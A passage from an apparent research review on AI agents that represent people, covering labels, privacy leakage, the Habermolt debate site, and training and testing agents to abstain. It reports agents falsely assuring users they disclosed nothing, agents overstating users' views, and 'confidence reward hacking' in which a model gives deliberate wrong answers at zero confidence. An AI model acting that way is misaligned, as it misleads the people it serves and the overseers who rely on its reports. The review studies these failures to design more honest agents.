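Robb's proposed label, "Sent By Muse", wouldn't tell a buyer whether the software knew that Robb was at home. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a review of 93 systems that simulate dead people, found the same limit. Thirty-four of the systems clearly labelled their output as synthetic, but such a label doesn't show whether the words repeat a recording, draw on a documented memory, or are a plausible invention. For 44 of the 93, there was little public information about what the output was based on. The review suggests clearly separating recorded speech from inferred speech.

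An AI label also affects what readers think of the sender. According to *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), earlier experiments found that recipients trust a text less if they believe AI wrote it, and see the sender's use of AI as a sign of low effort and insincerity. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Readers seem partly right to do this when the assistant chose the words, since the message's tone then shows little about Maya. But the loss of trust gives users a reason to leave the label off.

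More specific labels may work better. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI label with an indicator of how much of a text had been verified. People told true from false more accurately with the indicator, and one participant said the plain label "seemed like a warning vs being informative". The texts weren't messages sent on anyone's behalf, but the result supports marking individual claims, not just the whole message.

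Confidence ratings are easy to misread. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one participant took a chatbot's high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between conflicting interpretations within one interview. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high", but "I'm 90 per cent sure Maya supports the delay" could still lead Tom to think someone had asked her. The assistant would do better to add, "I haven't asked her. I'm going by a remark she made about another product." Nobody has tested whether that wording works.

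### What a refusal gives away

If the assistant declines to answer, Tom may still draw a conclusion. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which people had less trust in those who withheld personal information. In one test, which PBS describes, participants preferred a job candidate who admitted getting an F to one who didn't answer the question 89 per cent of the time. The silent candidate couldn't have had a worse grade, and participants thought both had probably failed.

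The bad impression arose when the person chose to withhold the information, so "Maya would rather not say" invites suspicion. It may also be false, since she may not know that anyone asked. "I can't speak for her on the launch date" attributes the missing answer to the assistant's limits. This advice is an extrapolation, since the experiments didn't involve agents.

Careful wording won't hide Maya's view if the assistant answers whenever she agrees with Tom and declines whenever she doesn't, because Tom will soon learn what a refusal means. On subjects it may not discuss, the assistant should give the same reply whatever the record contains, whether Maya has written a private note in favour of March, a note against it, or nothing.

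An answer can also reveal a fact without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented users whose records pointed to something sensitive, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. Models replied to the users' routine requests about hotels, travel and meals. For a user with diabetes, one reply asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. A second model then read only the request and the reply and guessed what the sensitive fact was.

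When told to protect privacy, three of the five models tested named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The second model still guessed the fact within three tries in 16.2 to 25.2 per cent of cases, after subtracting the rate for users without the sensitive records. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, so a single reply would leak less often. The agent can often meet the need discreetly, for example by asking whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why.

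### Habermolt

Most research on agents that speak for people takes place in a laboratory. An exception is Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate political, social and ethical questions for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* on the site's first 140 deliberations, to which 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions by late May 2026.

An agent first interviews its user in an informal chat and saves what it considers worth keeping in a free-text memory. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets, and joins only those where it judges its memory sufficient to represent the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting the user. Users can instead send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them on that topic before taking part. People can also connect agents they run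 themselves.

The agents then look for a position that the group can share. Each may propose a joint statement, and each ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares proposals in pairs, determines the winner. When someone adds a proposal later, the site places it in the middle of each agent's existing ranking, where it stays until that agent next runs. A user's ranking can therefore contain a placement that neither the user nor the agent chose.

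Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. Each week it also emails users one of their agent's recent actions to review. A language model uses the user's stored memory to pick the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

The instructions for writing opinions conflict with marking guesses. They require the agent to open with a clear claim and forbid "however" and other hedges. If the memory doesn't clearly show the user's view, the agent must write "I don't have a clear position on this". That is better than inventing a view, but it appears as the user's opinion, so readers will think the user is undecided when the agent doesn't know what the user thinks.

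#### How alike the opinions are

Low and colleagues had no direct measure of the opinions' accuracy, so they measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were to one another. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is higher when the texts are closer in meaning.

| How the opinion came about | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the site, without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
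| Agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user. Opinions from longer user profiles were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others (the rank correlation between profile length and similarity was +0.15).

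These results fit the earlier finding that Peng's twins drift towards the model's default answer. But similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong, because the users may agree with one another. An agent that made up opinions at random would also score very well on diversity. The 33 interview-based opinions come from people who cared enough about a topic to be interviewed, and such people may hold more distinctive views. To measure accuracy, the researchers would have to check each opinion with the user, preferably by asking for the user's view before showing what the agent wrote.

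A comparison of ten ways to produce the joint statement has a similar weakness. Two language models judged the site's own method the most representative, but they compared each statement with the agents' profiles and opinions, so a statement could score well by matching agents that misrepresented their users.

#### What users corrected

Of the 91 users with an opinion from an agent on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked.

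A few users did explain their objections to the agent, in 12 exchanges that led to 9 saved revisions. Some complained that the agent had overstated their view. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always" to "generally". The ban on hedging may have encouraged such errors. Other users wanted the agent to acknowledge a second position alongside the first, or to use simpler language. About half of the exchanges followed an email about actions picked for their high risk of misrepresentation, so the exchanges don't show how often agents exaggerate.

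### The right outcome with the wrong words

Whether an agent in such a debate represents someone well depends on what counts as success. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define it by the result. Their agent doesn't have to say what the person would have said. It has to produce outcomes that are equally good, on average, for the people involved:

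representativity = max *D*( E[*Q*(ω) | person], E[*Q*(ω) | agent] ).

Here ω is the outcome, *Q* scores how good it is for each participant, E is the average over chance, and *D* measures the difference between the two averages. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and scoring functions considered. Despite the name, a lower figure is better, and zero means that replacing the person with the agent makes no difference to the outcome.

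This definition rightly ignores differences of style, but it also ignores any statement that doesn't affect the result. Suppose nine people vote on the March delay by simple majority. Eight support it and Maya opposes it. If her assistant votes yes, the delay passes 9–0 instead of 8–1, and the assistant gets a perfect score of zero because the outcome is the same. But the minutes record her support for something she opposes. If the set of procedures also included a rule requiring unanimity, the assistant would fail, because her vote would decide the matter. The definition therefore protects people's actual views only where misstating them would change the result under one of the procedures considered.

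Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion and then critiqued an AI-written draft of a joint statement. An AI mediator then revised the draft. The researchers trained language models to write the critiques in people's place. Revised statements based on the models' critiques scored about as well for participants as those based on the real critiques, although another model estimated the scores.

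One participant accepted the idea of a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's critique for this person only endorsed the draft and described it as capturing the nuances. The larger model's critique included the worry. Replacing one person's critique changed the joint statement only slightly, and by about the same amount whichever model wrote the replacement, probably because the mediator tended to disregard outlying critiques. An unchanged outcome is therefore weak evidence that an agent spoke accurately for one person, especially someone with an unusual view.

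Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations, not as substitutes for people who are accountable for decisions. They add that the best test of a representative is whether people endorse it, but they didn't measure endorsement.

### What people think of being represented

Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, did ask the people represented. Their 746 American participants each helped to divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy, such as limits on surveillance and personal ownership of data. Everyone went through three processes, in random order and on different topics:

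- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public, while a further AI drafted the budget.
- With an agent representative, an AI interviewed the participant and then took part in the debate for them.
- With a single AI, the drafting system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate.

At the end, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the agent representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. People therefore liked speaking for themselves best, followed by having a representative, then only giving input.

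Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This matches the questionnaire that followed each process, on which representatives scored 0.26 standardised units above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. On the final comparison the leads were 0.33 and 0.57, so representatives closed about 58 per cent of the gap. For perceived fairness, representatives closed 82 per cent of the gap, and the remaining difference from direct discussion wasn't statistically significant.

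Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said, but these judgements explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. Some participants said they had no agency in the discussion, and one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". More accurate agents might not close the gap, because people seem to value taking part as well as having their views reported.

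Taking part also changes people's views. Participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. An agent that faithfully repeats what its principal said beforehand may miss the view she would have reached in the discussion.

An important limit of the study is that the participant was the only human present, even in direct discussion. When asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly, but none of them had tried the human discussion.

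In a separate experiment with 5,947 simulated debates, agents had more influence on the budget when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, and when they spoke later. So two people can get different results even if their agents report their views equally accurately. In Maya's 9–0 vote, an inaccurate report left the result unchanged. Both cases are reasons to check what an agent said separately from what it achieved.

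### Why correction afterwards often fails

Habermolt gives users full control over what their agents have written, but that helps little if they don't know there is a mistake. The agents work while their users are away, and each contribution gives users more to review. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse the more useful the platform is to someone.

People also let statements about themselves stand when they are present to correct them. In a pilot with eight participants, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that people usually didn't correct a customer-support agent when it mentioned something about them. Agents with memory made about four times as many such statements, so their users had far more to check. The pilot doesn't show how many of the statements were wrong, so some may not have needed correcting.

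An agent's own account of its work may hide what needs correcting. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents learned a private fact on one website and then had to complete a task on another, after the user had told them not to share personal details. In one case, an agent learned that its user belonged to a trade union and then had to register the user for a community event, either through the union or "without an organization". Across six models, agents revealed the private fact through such choices in 61.1 per cent of sessions. In 34.5 per cent of those sessions, they then assured the user that they had disclosed nothing. The false assurance may not have been deliberate, since the agents often failed to recognise that a choice can disclose a fact, but a user who believes it has no reason to check.

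Habermolt's weekly email partly solves this problem by showing the user a doubtful statement. But the model picks that statement by checking opinions against the stored memory, so if the memory is wrong, an opinion that follows from it will not seem doubtful.

Even a user who finds an error may fail to fix it. One Habermolt user objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point in its new draft but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. When a correction reaches the agent's memory, it changes only future contributions. Similar opinions in earlier deliberations stay as they are unless the user finds and edits each one.

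An edit can't make people forget what they have read. For this reason, Huang and colleagues count any sensitive fact that a recipient works out as a permanent disclosure. An opinion wrongly attributed to someone is easier to take back than a true secret, but Tom may have already acted on it, and a retraction can look like a change of mind.

#### Proposed changes

Low and colleagues suggest prompting users to review opinions while they are on the site, sending reminders more often, and escalating statements with a high risk of misrepresentation. They would also ask users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". If the agent was wrong, the site should look for the same error in older opinions, but if the user has changed her mind, those opinions may have been accurate when the agent wrote them. Tracing an error requires the source-tracked memory described earlier,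 with each entry also linked to the opinions that relied on it.

A different approach is to get the person's approval before anyone hears the statement. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes SecondVoice, a device that speaks up for people during in-person discussions. In the study, each statement it made was a single point that the participant had confirmed. This avoids most of the need for correction, but the person has to be available, whereas Habermolt's agents are meant to take part when their users can't.

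Maya's assistant can't rely on Tom to visit a page and notice that an opinion has changed. Suppose it told him that it expected her to support the delay, and she lands and says that she opposes it. It should correct its own record and, with her permission, write to him:

> Earlier I guessed that Maya would support delaying the launch to March. I was wrong. She has told me she opposes it. If you passed my guess on to anyone, could you let them know?

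In the message, the assistant makes clear that the mistake was its own and that Maya hasn't changed her mind. To send it, the assistant must have kept a copy of what it told Tom and a list of anyone else who received the same guess.

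## Training the behaviour

Permission ledgers, source labels and approval of drafts control an assistant from outside the language model. A developer can also train the model itself, often by *reinforcement learning*. The model responds to many practice questions, a grader scores each response, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Whether the model learns to say "I don't know" when that is true therefore depends on how the grader scores that response.

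No published study appears to have trained a model to recognise when it has no basis to speak for a particular person. Most research on training models to abstain uses questions with one correct answer, such as trivia and mathematics, so applying its results to a person's opinions is an extrapolation.

### Why models learn to guess

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose Maya's assistant has a 10 per cent chance of guessing her view. A guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never scores worse, however small the chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models also favour guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. A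 developer who wants high scores on these benchmarks has a reason to train a model to guess.

The problem starts even earlier, when a model learns to predict text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, shows that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors even if the training text contains no mistakes, while recurring patterns such as grammar don't. Maya's opinion of the March launch is an extreme case of a one-off detail, because it almost certainly appears nowhere in the training text. The text does, however, contain plenty about what engineers are supposed to be like.

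### Penalising wrong answers

Suppose the grader instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns an average of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is more than 0 only if *p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 19 above 95 per cent.

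The last figure matches the earlier threshold for the launch, where asking Maya carried a penalty of 1 and misstating her view carried a penalty of 20. Compared with asking, a correct answer lowers the penalty by 1 and a wrong one raises it by 19.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question, so that the same model could answer freely about sandwiches and cautiously about launches. Models have been slow to learn to follow a stated threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that was trained with randomly drawn thresholds but still refused about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test called RiskEval produced a similar result, and another study found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining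 than to the penalty for errors.

One possible reason is the way training compares responses. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same scoring rule on a smaller scale. At a threshold of 95 per cent, a correct answer earns 0.05, a wrong one −0.95 and an abstention 0. The model produces several responses to each question, and training reinforces those that score better than the others. If every response is an answer, a correct one scores exactly 1 more than a wrong one at any threshold, so the threshold has no effect on what the model learns. The threshold matters only if at least one response is an abstention, and a model that always guesses never abstains. A developer can avoid this problem by first showing the model examples of good abstentions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language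 Models* (2026) found that such examples can help if the developer uses them carefully.

Simpler rewards with no stated threshold have also changed models' behaviour. The same study found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full marks for correct answers and for openly expressing uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent, so it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. However, a model could get a perfect score under this reward by declining every question.

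#### Training a separate checker

Terven and colleagues compared training the answering model itself with training a second model to decide which of the unchanged model's answers to release. Both approaches used Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. The table averages results for thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent. TriviaQA is a trivia test that also supplied the training questions. The systems hadn't trained on the questions in NQ-Open. The score uses the penalties described above, so declining everything earns 0.

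| System | TriviaQA answered | TriviaQA answers wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Highest-scoring version of the trained model | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model, filtered by its own calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 63.6% | −0.031 |
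| Original model with a trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 43.0% | −0.012 |

The checker let through more trivia answers than the confidence filter, and fewer of them were wrong. Training the answering model made it far more cautious, but none of the four versions was reliably better than the others, because the results varied between repeated runs. The checker also took less time to train, with 1.9 hours in total for its three runs, compared with 23.7 hours for the answering model's twelve.

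On NQ-Open, every system scored below zero, the score for declining every question. At the 85 per cent threshold, the checker should have released only answers with at least that chance of being right, but a third of those it released were wrong. The strict automatic grading marked some valid answers wrong, but correcting the cases that a person reviewed didn't bring the checker's score above zero.

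A checker for Maya's assistant would read her record as well as the question and the draft. A developer could keep the same checker when replacing the model that writes the drafts, but would need to test it again. The NQ-Open result suggests that a checker trained on questions about meetings may release bad answers about product decisions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being honest about it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced such a method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is

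correctness − (confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose the assistant says "yes" with 80 per cent confidence. If it is right, it scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and if it is wrong, it scores 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. If its real chance of being right is only 60 per cent, it scores 0.32 on average. Had it stated 60 per cent, it would have scored 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36. Whatever the assistant's real chance of being right, it gets the highest average score by stating that chance. Rules with this property are called *proper scoring rules*.

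Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They tested it on that dataset and six others.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

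RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the error compared with the original model, but the remaining gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is large. When the model trained only for correctness was prompted to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

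RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. If a model's stated confidence *p* matches its chance of being correct, its average reward is *p*². A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being correct therefore gets an average reward of 0.01, slightly more than the 0 for a wrong answer given with zero confidence. The model still makes weak guesses, with suitably low confidence, and the developer needs a separate rule to withhold them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes training the decision to answer or abstain directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward but also uses the confidence expressed in the model's reasoning.

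#### When a wrong answer pays

The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, the assistant could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with 60 per cent confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it can happen selectively on practical datasets. Some rewards that include correctness are also vulnerable. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the honest 60 per cent answer scores about −0.07 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores zero.

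Tan and colleagues also showed that RLCR and Kalai's penalties belong to the same family. Adding up Kalai's reward at every threshold *t* below the model's stated confidence, weighted by 2(1 − *t*), gives exactly the RLCR reward. Other weights make a model lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. An agent that speaks for someone should probably lean towards underconfidence, since an unnecessary question usually does less harm than a false statement.

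### Right answers without evidence

As the engineers' survey showed, an assistant can be well calibrated and still have no basis to speak for its principal. Rewarding it for matching the principal's answer can even teach it to answer without a basis. Suppose a match scores 1, a mismatch loses 19, and 97 of the 100 engineers favour the delay. Always saying "yes" then scores 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40 on average, so the assistant learns to answer from the job title. A higher penalty only raises the share of engineers who must agree before relying on the stereotype gives a positive average reward.

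The reward has to depend on whether the record supports the answer as well as on whether the answer is right. The following scheme is an untested proposal that extends the penalty rule:

| Response | Record contains a basis | Record contains no basis |
|---|---|---|
| States the person's real view | +1 | −19 |
| States a different view | −19 | −19 |
| Says it can't tell, or asks | 0 | 0 |

The important entry is the −19 for a guess that happens to be right. With this penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance that the answer is both right and supported by the record is more than 95 per cent. If half of the practice records contain no basis, always saying "yes" now scores an average of −9.3.

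The grader also needs a way to decide whether a free-text answer has support. A prompt in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could be adapted for this. It instructs a model to decide whether a user profile states a known preference specifically, states it in more general terms, lacks it or contradicts it, and to quote the evidence. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the record, but not that they support the claim.

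### Making the practice data

A developer needs pairs of records that differ only in the evidence they contain. The developer could start from long interviews with real people who have also answered separate questions about their views, as Park's participants did, and who agree to this use.

1. Pick a question that the person has answered and that the interview also covers, such as whether she would accept a pay cut to work from home.
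2. Mark every passage in the interview that bears on it.
3. Keep one copy intact and label it "basis".
4. Remove the marked passages from another copy, replace them with passages of similar length on other subjects, and label it "no basis".
5. Have people read the edited copy and check that the answer can't still be inferred from what remains.

Damani and colleagues used a similar method for their factual questions. They removed neither, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, but gave every question eight paragraphs so that the model couldn't tell from the length whether any were missing. The developer must also avoid giving the answer away through the choices. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for choosing between options, adds an abstain option to some practice questions and removes the correct answer from only some of those, so the presence of the option doesn't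 show whether to choose it.

The last check is necessary because people return to the same subjects throughout an interview. Someone who no longer mentions working from home may still describe a two-hour commute that she hates. She would probably like to work from home, then, but her dislike of the commute doesn't show that she would give up pay to do so.

In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a prompt for creating practice conversations gives an example of when it is reasonable to infer something a user hasn't said. A user who asks for low-sugar recipes reveals only that he watches his sugar. If he adds that his mother has been nagging him about sugar since her doctor put her on metformin, a diabetes drug, a reader can infer a history of diabetes on his mother's side. The training data should reward single, well-supported inferences like this one, or the model will learn only to repeat what users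 say.

#### Including unusual people

The paired records still allow a shortcut. The model could learn to detect whether the interview discusses the subject and, if it does, give the stereotypical answer without using what the person said. If 97 per cent of the people in the data fit the stereotype, this shortcut scores 0 on the edited records and an average of 0.40 on the intact ones.

The data should therefore include many people whose views are not what their job, age or politics would suggest. If they make up half of the intact records, the shortcut averages −9 on those records, and the model has to read the passage. This sample overstates how common such people are, so the developer should afterwards calibrate the model's confidence on a more representative group.

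The training examples should also vary in whether the agent has permission to answer. Each interview could come with an instruction that covers the question or one that doesn't, which makes four combinations with the two kinds of record. Without this variation, the model may learn that good evidence is enough to justify speaking for someone. Even with it, training produces only a tendency to respect permissions, so the software should still block messages that the principal hasn't authorised.

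### Training models to ask

When an agent has no basis to speak for Maya and she is available, it is often best to ask her a question. In STaR-GATE (Andukuri et al., 2024), one model asks questions and another plays a user with a hidden profile. A response written with full knowledge of the profile serves as the target. Training reinforces the questions that make the target response more likely, so the questioning model learns to ask for information that changes what it would write.

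CollabLLM (Wu et al., 2025) simulates how a conversation would continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply for how the whole conversation turns out. A clarifying question brings no immediate reward, but it can lead to one by preventing a useless draft three turns later. The reward function also penalises long conversations.

Such a penalty matters because a simulated user never gets tired of answering, so without it, the best strategy in training is to ask about everything. But when Wang and colleagues tested agents, the one that always asked did worse than the one that never asked.

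A simulated user also usually has an answer ready, whereas Maya may not have decided. If every practice question produces a clear preference, the model may learn to press for one. The training data should therefore include people who reply "I don't know yet", and the model should be rewarded for reporting that answer. *Vision* (2026), a paper on household assistants, argues that an assistant should learn to recognise when a person has no stable preference. It also suggests matching the question to the information the assistant lacks. If the assistant is relying mainly on what most people want, it might ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows her habit but not her current situation, it might ask whether she is working at her screen.

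The model also has to use the replies without adding to them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tells the model that writes the final response to use only the preferences a user has mentioned and "neutral defaults" for everything else. Those defaults work for explaining a problem to the user, because a plain style suits most readers, but not for stating her opinion, because no answer about the March launch is neutral.

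### Learning from how people want their memories used

A developer can train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward instead of a hand-written scoring rule. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports only the first step, for assistants that remember their users. Eighty-seven people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair used the person's stored memories.

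Memories didn't reliably improve responses. When the instructions told the model to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the response with memories in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and the one without in 41.9 per cent. When the instructions encouraged as much personal detail as possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent. The researchers selected pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference, so the figures don't represent ordinary use.

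On the 291 comparisons in which participants had a strong preference, automatic judges chose the response with memories more often than participants did. Participants chose it 45.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 acting as judge and 81.1 per cent for an existing reward model. A developer who used either model as the grader would probably train an assistant to bring in more personal information than people want.

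The new reward model predicted the choices of people it hadn't trained on with 72.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.0 per cent for always picking the response without memories. The participants were not perfectly consistent. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they picked the same side in 73.9 per cent of cases where their preference had been strong.

Two of the reward model's features come close to rewarding evidential support. It favoured responses when the memories justified their assumptions about the user, and marked down those that assumed more than the question established. But the two features with the most weight were the number of headings and the length of the response, so an assistant trained on this reward might learn to present guesses in long responses with many headings. Nobody has yet used the reward model to train an assistant. The participants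 also judged responses addressed to themselves, not messages about them to someone else.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also use written rules to train a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own responses using a list of principles. A model then judges which of two responses follows the principles better, and its judgments provide the reward. For Maya's assistant, one principle might be: "State a person's view only if you can point to the words that support it."

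This needs far fewer human labels than collecting preferences, but it depends on the judge applying the principle correctly. In the memory study, giving the judge written criteria raised its accuracy only from 58.1 to 59.6 per cent. The reward model did much better by learning from people's choices how much weight to give each criterion. Many of the models in Sun's self-audits also failed to recognise their own unsupported claims. It is safer to use principles to generate practice responses, which people check against the record before training.

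### Empty hedges

If the grader treats every expression of uncertainty as an abstention, the model can learn to add "might" to the same guesses. It could then say "Maya might well support the delay" without being penalised, although Tom will probably take that as a yes.

Paired records make such hedges easier to catch. A useful hedge appears only when the passages are missing. If the assistant writes "Maya might support it" whether or not they are present, Tom can't tell from "might" what evidence there is. The grader should therefore treat a hedged opinion with no basis as a claim, and give less than full marks for hedging something the person plainly said. When the principal has asked for a best guess, the grader can reward a prediction if the assistant states what it is based on and that the person hasn't given an answer.

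### New people and new actions

A model can memorise the people in its training data instead of learning the rule. To reduce this risk, the developer should use many people with only a few questions each, and vary which subjects are missing from the edited records. If the missing passages always concern politics, the model may learn to avoid politics. The results on NQ-Open and the six unfamiliar tests after RLCR suggest that the model is likely to lose some reliability even with these precautions.

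Most training on abstention teaches a model to write a particular kind of sentence, which is a further problem for agents that use tools. Maya's assistant could learn to tell Tom "I can't speak for her" and still tick "supports" on an online form, since a tick doesn't look like a statement. The closest research is on agents that search for information before answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives such agents a reward for abstaining that depends on how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, and lowers the reward during training when necessary. Its agents only answer questions, so the method doesn't address forms, votes or bookings made in someone's name.

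The assistant would have to practise those actions in a simulated inbox, calendar or website, with the same paired records behind it. The grader would score what the assistant submitted, including any boxes it ticked and defaults it left in place. Some forms should have no "unknown" option, so that the only correct response is to leave the form unsent and ask.

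## Testing the behaviour

A developer who has trained Maya's assistant in this way still has to check that it answers when it has a basis and abstains when it doesn't. Many existing tests can't show this because they score agents only on finished tasks. *Designing for Doubt* gives two examples. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a program that returned only empty responses scored 38 per cent, more than GPT-4o, because the grader accepts any result that matches the expected one, however the agent reached it. Graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that abstains as to one that leaks its user's credit card details.

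A test with only questions the assistant should decline would be no better, because an assistant that declined everything would get full marks.

### Matched pairs

Suppose Maya has authorised her AI assistant to answer questions about the launch, and a test asks it whether she supports launching in March. In one version, the record contains her note saying that March is the right choice, so the assistant should answer. The other version is identical except that the note is missing, so the assistant should ask her or decline. The assistant passes only if it gets both versions right.

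An assistant that always answers gets the second version wrong every time, and one that always refuses gets the first version wrong every time, so neither passes any pairs. An assistant that ignores the record and answers a random share *a* of the questions passes a pair with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25 per cent. To do better, an assistant has to tell the two versions apart.

### AgentAbstain

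*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to agents that use tools. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, covering work such as email, travel and banking. The two tasks in a pair differ in one respect, which may be the instruction, the data or the tools. Language models generated the tasks. Three people each checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 of them as well designed.

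The pairs cover eight reasons to abstain. The last column averages the results of the 17 models tested.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | Book the same cabin class as before, and a different one | 33% |
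| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to the company's Slack | 36% |
| Missing tool | Convert a file, using tools that can only read files | 67% |
| Failing tool | A check required before a cancellation keeps returning an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | A file gives its version as 2024, but the official registry says 2025 | 28% |
| Risk found during the task | A document turns out to be confidential and under embargo | 55% |

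An agent can notice the first five problems before it starts, but the last three only by using its tools. This made little difference to how hard the problems were. The kind of problem mattered more, and the agents recognised a missing tool much more reliably than a contradiction between two sources, such as the one between Maya's old remark about bugs and her newer message about the trade fair.

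Whether an agent passes depends on two checks. Software searches the log for critical actions, such as sending a message or paying money, and a judge model, GPT-5.4, reads the final response to see whether the agent declined or asked a question. If the task was to change something, the agent must pass both checks. If the task was only to report something, only the judge model's result counts. An agent that stops without explanation fails, because its user can't tell what happened.

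The table shows six of the 17 models.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
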